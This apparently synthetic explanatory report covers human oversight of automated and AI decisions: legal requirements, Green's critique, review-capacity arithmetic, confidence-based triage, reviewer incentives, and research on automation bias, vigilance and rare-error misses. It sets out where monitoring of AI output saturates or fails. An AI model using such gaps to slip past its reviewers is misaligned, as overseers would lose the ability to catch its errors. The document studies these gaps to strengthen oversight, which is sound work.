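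Legal advice for employers, published by Chambers, gives a practical version of the test, in which a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London's public bodies, adds that review should be timely and competent. In the impact assessment for its draft guidance, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

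### American agencies and weapons

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply. They must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, train and assess the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

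Military systems have separate rules. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons can select and engage targets after a person activates them, and people may exercise this judgement when they decide where, when and against what to activate them. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often think it does.

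The directive sets stricter requirements for preparation. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but there are exceptions, including some defensive systems under human supervision.

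On presence, competence and proof, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Must a person be present? | Must they be competent? | Must anyone prove that they catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, but not for each output | Yes | No |
| AI Act, face matches | Two people for each match acted on, with exceptions | Yes | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only to avoid the restrictions, or when the affected person asks | Regulators expect it | No |
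| UK data protection law | Same, with looser restrictions | Guidance expects it | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact uses | Yes, with training and assessment | No, though agencies must test the system |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, but not for each engagement | Yes, with training | No, though developers must test the weapon |

A benefits office could therefore assign a trained and fully authorised caseworker who catches one error in twenty. A regulator might argue that this oversight isn't "effective", a word Article 14 uses but doesn't define. But the regulator would first need to know what share of errors the caseworker catches, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to collect that figure.

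### The assumptions that regulators now question

Some regulators doubt that human overseers can do what these laws assume they can. A 2025 paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight, several of which closely match assumptions in the laws.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) disputes the assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool called HART from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone. This is close to the EU Court of Justice's reasoning in its SCHUFA ruling, although the EDPS paper does not offer legal interpretation.

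Another assumption is that a person with the power to override will be free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, so they formally had the authority that Article 26 requires. But they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

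The paper also questions whether explanations help overseers, since a neat explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. It further questions whether overseers share the law's aims. In a Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals, participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

The assumption that oversight can make up for a bad system has the widest consequences. IBM sold Watson for Oncology to recommend cancer treatments, and some of its recommendations were unsafe. The company relied on doctors to catch them, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system confidently. Organisations that rely on a human check may also test the system less thoroughly.

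The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants human oversight to complement sound systems, not replace them. In its checklist, EDPS (2026), it tells EU institutions to define and document their oversight arrangements and to make them more robust where the risks are higher. The law firm DLA Piper also recommends the checklist to private companies, as a way to turn the legal concept of human oversight into a process they can carry out and prove they followed.

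### Green's case against oversight policies

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines "meaningful" precisely. Green notes that supporters of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons also struggle to define the term.

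The first part of the critique is that people can't do the job, because they follow bad algorithmic advice and overrule good advice. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants the tool would have released, and more often when the defendant is Black. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, yet they then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

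The second part is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a sentencing judge's use of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias but allowed judges to use the scores as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

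Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief said that the technology hadn't failed and that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective had been careless, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system with that record.

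I think it matters that these two parts are separable.

Even if reviewers caught every false match, that would not address the objection that police should not scan crowds at all, and better review would make it harder to argue.

### Justify first, then ask the public

Green proposes making agencies justify a system in two stages before they use it. Green does not propose removing the human and letting the algorithm decide.

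In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Adding up a claimant's payslips needs little discretion, so a well-tested program could do most of it, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. Deciding whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment needs a lot of discretion, and an untrustworthy algorithm should not be used for it. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

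If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it would also have to produce evidence that they can, because the default assumption would be that oversight doesn't work. Developers would run experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as they already do with new regulations.

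The AI Act, which was still a proposal when Green wrote, now requires a small part of what Green recommended. Article 27 requires public bodies and some other deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe their oversight measures. It does not require them to provide evidence that the measures work or to get public approval.

### Replies to Green

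The evidence better supports the claim that we should not assume oversight works than the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of an algorithm's errors, and leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. Whether some of the overrides that Green counts as harmful are in fact harmful also depends on the goal. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may be biased, or may be less willing to risk a new crime, though the racial disparities are much harder to defend.

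Another reply is to improve the rules. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the GDPR and the AI Act fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. Legislators could require tests of reviewers, which is the most persuasive part of Green's proposal and doesn't depend on the rest. Democratic approval also has limits, because councillors can approve a bad system and a private company with thousands of agents has no council to approve them.

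Green's evidence is weakest against the objection that human review was never meant only to catch errors. Someone who loses their income may be owed an explanation from a person they can question, and a hearing from someone who can change the outcome. The British safeguards largely serve these purposes by letting people get information about a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Green partly agrees with the objection, and cites arguments that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

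Reviewing an appeal is also easier than routine checking. The caseworker no longer has to find one bad recommendation among hundreds, because the claimant whose insurance payout the software counted as income knows what went wrong and can bring the insurer's letter. But she sees only the cases of people who complain. Green warns that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that those who succeed may wait a long time without the money.

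## How much AI output can people review?

Article 26 of the AI Act does not mention caseloads, so each organisation has to work out how much its reviewers can check. If N reviewers each spend H minutes a day on reviews, and one proper review takes t minutes, they can review NH/t outputs a day. Coverage, c, is that capacity divided by the number of outputs the AI system produces a day, capped at 1. If the reviewers choose outputs at random and catch a share h of the errors they look at, they catch c × h of all the errors.

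People read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week, or 0.05 percent. If those 50 were a random sample, readers who caught every problem in them would still find only about one in 2,000 of the problems in the flagged transcripts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four reviewers each have 360 minutes a day and need 6 minutes per review, so together they can check 240 outputs. The AI system produces 1,200 outputs a day, and 1 percent of them, or 12, are wrong.

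The reviewers could carefully check 240 randomly chosen outputs and catch 80 percent of the errors in those 240. They could skim all 1,200, at 72 seconds each, and catch 15 percent of all the errors. Or they could rank the outputs by risk and carefully check the riskiest 240. Suppose those 240 contain 70 percent of all the errors.

| Approach | Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Detection rate | Errors caught per day |
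|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random 240 carefully | 240 | 2.4 | 80% | 1.9 |
| Skim everything | 1,200 | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Check the riskiest 240 carefully | 240 | 8.4 | 80% | 6.7 |

Skimming lets the organisation report that people review every output, but it catches slightly fewer errors than carefully reading a fifth of the outputs. When there is more output than reviewers can handle, the number of errors they catch depends on h/t, the detection rate per minute spent. Here, h/t is 13.3 percentage points per minute for careful review and 12.5 for skimming. Skimming would catch more errors than careful review if most were visible at a glance, such as a missing signature, but far fewer if reviewers had to open a source document to find them.

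Some evidence suggests that people review less well when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

The 80 percent is also generous, since detection rates tend to fall when errors are rare.

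Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. In the random sample, 237.6 of the 240 outputs are correct on an average day. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of those, they reject 11.9 correct outputs along with the 1.9 errors they catch, so about 14 percent of their rejections are errors. In the ranked sample, the share is about 37 percent.

Someone has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. If that takes 20 minutes per rejection and the same four people do it, the average time per output rises from 6 minutes to 7.15, and capacity drops from 240 outputs a day to about 200.

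### How well can AI systems rank their own errors?

Ranking more than triples the number of errors caught in the example, so it matters whether real rankings are that good. An obvious way to rank outputs is to ask the AI system how confident it is in each one. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits. Each audit asks a question about a patient's past records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and a percentage confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the audit goes to a clinician. Otherwise, the verdict stands.

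The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95 percent confident that at least 76 percent of the final verdicts were right. This is a modest target, since nearly one verdict in four could still be wrong.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. But GPT-5.4 qualified only when clinicians reviewed 39.2 percent of its audits, compared with 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 audits.

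The gap arose because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In the more confident half of each system's audits, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2 percent. The less confident half therefore contained about 70 percent of Sonnet 5's errors and 62 percent of GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 systems, accuracy barely predicted how well a system ranked its own outputs.

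The ranking in the worked example is optimistic by this standard, because it puts 70 percent of the errors into a fifth of the outputs, and Sonnet 5 needed half of them. If the four reviewers knew only which 600 outputs contained 70 percent of the errors, and checked 240 of those at random, they would catch 2.7 errors a day, down from 6.7 but still more than 1.9.

The review percentages are uncertain because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewed case would end up right 90 percent of the time, instead of having clinicians review the audits. If the true figure were 75 percent, Sonnet 5 would still qualify with the same threshold but GPT-5.4 would not. The assumption also limits the accuracy that review can achieve. At a target of 85 percent, clinicians had to review more than 90 percent of cases for every system, largely because the researchers added a five-point safety margin when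 they set the thresholds. This raised the target to 90 percent, the same accuracy they had assumed for the clinicians.

Comparisons at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence values were better at separating its errors from its correct answers. Yet to meet the target, clinicians had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's cases, against 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. None of Qwen's available thresholds came close to the target, and the nearest one that met it sent far more cases to review than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values and could meet the target only if clinicians reviewed every case.

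### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each catch a fraction h of errors, and they miss errors independently, having both check every output raises the detection rate to 1 − (1 − h)². Two reviewers who each catch 80 percent of errors would together catch 96 percent.

However, if the four reviewers check each output twice, they cover 120 outputs a day instead of 240. A random 120 contain 1.2 errors on average, of which they catch 1.15, down from 1.9 with single review. Double review therefore makes sense when one missed error would do serious harm, as with the face matches that Article 14 requires two people to confirm. When most of the output goes unread, single review catches more errors in total.

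It is also hard to get reviewers whose misses are independent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) does the same calculation for a person who catches 80 percent of hazards and an AI checker that catches 60 percent, and projects that together they catch 92 percent. This projection multiplies the two miss rates as if the misses were unrelated. If two reviewers each catch a share h of errors and their misses have a correlation of r, the chance that both miss an error is (1 − h)² + r × h × (1 − h). At h = 80 percent and r = 0.5, the pair catches 88 percent of errors, compared with 96 percent if their misses were unrelated. At r = 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

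A person's judgements and an AI's may not be independent of each other either. Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, studied hundreds of radiologists and found that those with an AI diagnostic tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement and didn't account for often having the same information as the AI. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI trained on different information may sometimes be more useful to a person.

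### Why reliable AI makes review more expensive to motivate

A reviewer can spend six minutes in front of an output without really examining it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers have to put effort into checking outputs that are almost always right. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their reasoning.

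In a simple model, an employer pays a reviewer a bonus b for each error caught. Let e be the system's error rate, h the chance that careful review catches an error when there is one, and k the dollar value the reviewer puts on the tiredness and boredom of examining one output carefully. Careful review earns the reviewer e × h × b per output on average, so it is worth the effort only if b is at least k/(eh). If h is 80 percent, the bonus must be at least 125 times k when e is 1 percent, and at least 1,250 times k if the system improves and e falls to 0.1 percent. For a reviewer who values the effort at 50 cents per output, the minimum bonus rises from $62.50 to $625.

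This version understates the problem. The bonus is ten times larger, but the employer pays it a tenth as often, so the average cost per reviewed output stays at k and only the cost per caught error goes up.

Bastani and Cachon's result concerns pay for accurate work, which costs the employer more. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat it as a special case of a more general theorem, in which pay depends on whether the final output is right and can't go below zero. Careful review raises the chance of a correct output by only e × h, or 0.8 percentage points in the example, so the reward for a correct output must also be at least 125k. But the employer pays this reward on nearly every output, including the 99 percent the AI would have got right anyway. The employer therefore pays about 125k per output for effort that costs the reviewer k, and about 1,250k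 after the AI improves.

More elaborate pay schemes can slow this growth. Yin and colleagues show that if a single accuracy-based scheme has to work at every error rate e, the minimum average payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer, but it may rise only with the logarithm of 1/e. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would then raise the minimum for a risk-neutral reviewer by half instead of tenfold.

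Their solution is for the employer to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5 percent of the outputs a reviewer sees are seeded, a bonus of 25k is enough however good the AI becomes. The four reviewers would then spend 12 of their 240 daily reviews on seeded errors and see about five of them for every real error. The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise seeded errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has really made.

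An employer may also decide that careful review isn't worth paying for. Wharton reports that Bastani and Cachon found a rational firm might delay adopting better AI, run the AI without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system to keep people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that a firm that needs a person's effort may invest less in making its AI reliable. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, add that firms may replace well-paid jobs that demand careful work with badly paid ones that don't, even when the careful work would create more value overall.

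These are all theoretical models, and few reviewers are paid for each error they find. Many care about the patient or the claimant, or fear blame. But fear of blame weakens in the same way, because a reviewer has a tenth as much to fear when errors are ten times rarer. Professional pride may weaken less as errors become rarer.

A reviewer's effort also depends on what she believes the error rate is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort. By the formula above, a reviewer who thinks a 1 percent error rate is 0.1 percent will want ten times the bonus.

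Bastani and Cachon's most practical suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If all the errors fell within a recognisable tenth of the outputs, reviewers would need to read only that tenth. The error rate there would be 10 percent, so the bonus for careful review could drop from 125k to 12.5k.

### When output grows faster than reviewers

In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 patent applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito reports this figure and says the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If examiners had just been keeping up in November, they would have had time for only 37 percent of December's applications. The surge could be a one-month anomaly, and the link to AI is unproven.

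Scientific publishing shows a similar pattern over a longer period. A study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) found that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

Software teams may face the same problem. Anthropic's customers who use Claude Code's auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. If a team's reviewers were already fully occupied, after an increase of that size they could review only 80 percent of the pull requests, unless they spent less time on each one.

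When review capacity is fixed, extra output adds errors without increasing the number reviewers catch. If the AI system in the worked example doubles its output to 2,400 a day, the four reviewers still catch 1.9 errors a day from a random sample, but the number they miss rises from 10.1 to 22.1. Even if the error rate halves at the same time, they miss 11 a day, or about 2,750 over a working year of 250 days. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by MIT Sloan, compares this kind of hidden risk to technical debt that will eventually come due.

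Hiring more reviewers may only briefly delay the point at which AI output exceeds what people can review. Naito measures the load on reviewers as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity stays fixed, it exceeds capacity after ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is today's capacity divided by today's load and g is the growth rate. An office with twice the capacity it needs and 30 percent annual growth in load reaches its limit in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff adds another 2.6 years. Cutting the growth rate to 15 percent instead would give it about five years in total.

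### The case for limiting what comes in

Naito concludes that institutions should cap the amount of material they accept for review. In the worked example, a cap of 240 outputs a day would let the reviewers check everything and reduce the errors that get past them from 10.1 a day to 0.5. The organisation would give up 960 outputs a day, about 950 of them correct. Ignoring the harm from false alarms, the cap is worthwhile only if an undetected error does more than 99 times as much harm as a correct output does good. That could easily be true of drug doses but is unlikely for product descriptions.

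A company that runs its own agents can cap their output by running fewer of them, but a patent office can't stop people from inventing things. If the office picks applications on their merits, it has to either trust an AI's judgement or use examiners' time. Naito therefore proposes scoring applications on features that a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references, because an application with fifty claims takes much longer to examine than one with three. Applicants who exceed the limit would wait longer.

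In Naito's simulations, load exceeds capacity a median of three years later with this design than with improved supervision alone. The inputs are assumptions, though, and most of the simulations show no advantage if the effect on load wears off within about six years.

The argument depends on the review load growing faster than reviewers' capacity. If AI tools let reviewers work faster every year, capacity could also grow by a constant percentage and might keep up. Naito objects that someone must then verify the AI that does the checking. This objection is fair if AI takes over the whole review, but weaker if AI finds the relevant page for a human reviewer.

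A cap also makes people wait, which can harm them. A benefits office that processed only as many claims as its caseworkers could check would make fewer mistakes but leave some claimants without money for months. Naito limits the proposal to fields where anyone can submit material and errors are severe, and excludes cases such as a hospital whose staff use AI on a caseload the hospital controls.

For AI agents, daily totals can hide a shortage of reviewers. The four reviewers can handle 240 actions a day, but only 40 an hour. If an agent produces all 240 in one hour, the last will wait about five hours for review. Unless the agent needs approval to act, it will have acted long before then. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the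 ways that systems of interacting agents can fail.

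## Why do competent reviewers miss AI errors?

A reviewer with enough time, the right documents and real authority will still miss some errors. Psychologists have studied the reasons since the 1940s, first with radar operators and pilots and more recently with doctors, recruiters and bank staff who get advice from AI. Much of their evidence comes from simulated tasks, and at least one famous laboratory result has not held up well in real work.

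### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of errors. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a 1990s experiment that measured both. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The instructions said that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

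The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students guessed that the aid was about 81 percent reliable when it was actually 94 percent reliable, so excessive trust doesn't explain their errors well. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

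The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who measured only total accuracy would see the improvement but might not notice that staff had started to miss problems they used to catch.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce these errors. Adding a co-pilot, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students that they must verify made no difference to either kind of error. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The co-pilot result is discouraging for rules that rely on a second reviewer, such as the AI Act's rule on face matches. However, the Act requires two separate verifications, whereas these pairs shared a screen and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems.

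Students in a simulator have little at stake, so it matters whether experts do better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image had a rating beside it that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

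| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the middle column includes cases where a correct rating helped the radiologist. The ratings did not come from a real AI, so the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI product. A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors with AI training are also vulnerable.

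In the experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants accepted 75.3 percent of an automated aid's correct recommendations and 56.6 percent of its wrong ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but they still accepted most of the wrong ones. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they did so. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that explanations also did little to help clinicians. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 percent, which could have been chance.

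Researchers disagree about how much a heavy workload contributes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier studies and concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The results from Skitka's students, who had to keep hold of a joystick, fit this conclusion. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly changed how often people missed errors or followed bad advice from prescribing software. The results may differ because the joystick needed attention throughout, while an interruption ends once someone has dealt with it.

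### Attention over a long shift

In 1943, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why air force operators were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

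*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that laws and manuals telling overseers to stay alert may do little to help.

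Psychologists still dispute whether a tired observer becomes less able to tell a signal from noise or needs more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring the ability to tell signal from noise, called sensitivity, as d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

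Suppose a caseworker starts the day catching 60 percent of wrong recommendations and rejecting 10 percent of correct ones, so that d′ is about 1.5. By the afternoon she catches only 45 percent of the wrong ones. If she now rejects only 5 percent of correct ones, d′ is still about 1.5. She can tell good recommendations from bad as well as before, but she has become more reluctant to object. If she still rejects 10 percent of correct ones, d′ has dropped to about 1.2, and she has become worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

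Early experiments supported both explanations. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Some researchers later suggested that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly. Klein and Feltmate note that the evidence for lost sensitivity has recently been challenged, partly because observers may stop watching for a while. An observer who is daydreaming reports no signals, real or false, which in the data looks like a mixture of reluctance and lost sensitivity. A break may help an observer whose mind has wandered, but one who is reluctant to report signals may instead need a manager who doesn't penalise false alarms.

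The decline in vigilance is much less apparent in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had published hundreds of papers on the decline but only four studies of people doing their actual jobs. The paper's own study covered 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The specialists detected cancer at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women, which took most of them over two hours.

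The specialists also made fewer false alarms as a session went on. They recalled 4.66 percent of women for further tests at the start and 3.24 percent by the 200th woman, while their time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and in one arm of the trial they read the batch in opposite orders. Both showed the same trends, so easier cases at the end of the batch can't explain them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the specialists came to need more evidence before recalling someone, and that this led to no extra missed cancers because they had started out recalling women with only minimal signs.

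An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar but less reassuring pattern. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false alarms fell by 19 percent, but the number of cancers detected also fell, by 5 percent. Reviewers who become more reluctant to object can therefore miss more real problems.

Mammogram readers choose their own pace and breaks, and each image stays on the screen until they have finished with it. Mackworth's observers couldn't control the pace or go back to a signal they had missed. A caseworker working through a queue of AI recommendations is more like the mammogram readers, so a long stretch of work may not by itself make her much less accurate. Someone watching a live system for brief signs of trouble is closer to Mackworth's observers.

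### Errors that hardly ever occur

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in images, as airport screeners look for knives in luggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets they missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

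If a reviewer of AI outputs behaved in the same way, she would miss 35 of the 500 errors in 1,000 outputs from a system that was wrong half the time, and 3 of the 10 errors in 1,000 outputs from a system that was wrong 1 percent of the time. Fewer errors get through in total with the second system, so the rarity effect is no reason to prefer worse AI. But it does make tests of reviewers less trustworthy when errors are common in the test. Someone who catches 93 percent of errors when half of the test items are wrong may catch only 70 percent at work, where errors are rarer.

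Reviewers tend to miss errors when errors are rare overall, and also when a particular type of error is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A caseworker who often sees misread payslips may therefore overlook a type of mistake she sees only once a year.

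The cause of the low-prevalence effect is disputed. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too quickly. Participants who were allowed to correct their last response caught many of their own mistakes. This suggests that something as simple as an undo button could help, but later work has been less encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

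In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. They compared how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10 percent or 50 percent of trials. If they are right, an undo button won't help reviewers much, because a person who wasn't paying attention doesn't know there is anything to correct.

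*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find the effect. Even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was fairly easy. That explanation fits the idea that people search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing, since even a superficial search would find an obvious target.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they have formed their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The obvious remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has committed to their own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing technique, because it forces people to think about the case first.

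Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had scripted its advice to be correct for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

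Half of the participants saw the AI's advice first. The others listened, gave an answer and stated how confident they were before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from about 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. All of the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58 percent of it, but they were still less accurate than people working without the AI. The answers that the second group gave before seeing the advice did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so neither tiredness nor the mismatched pictures can easily explain the drop. Some participants in this group answered correctly at first and then switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice.

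Answering before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52 percent of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65 percent for those who saw it from the start. With only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the 13-point gap is too uncertain to show that answering first does harm, but it does not support the idea that answering first protects people from bad advice.

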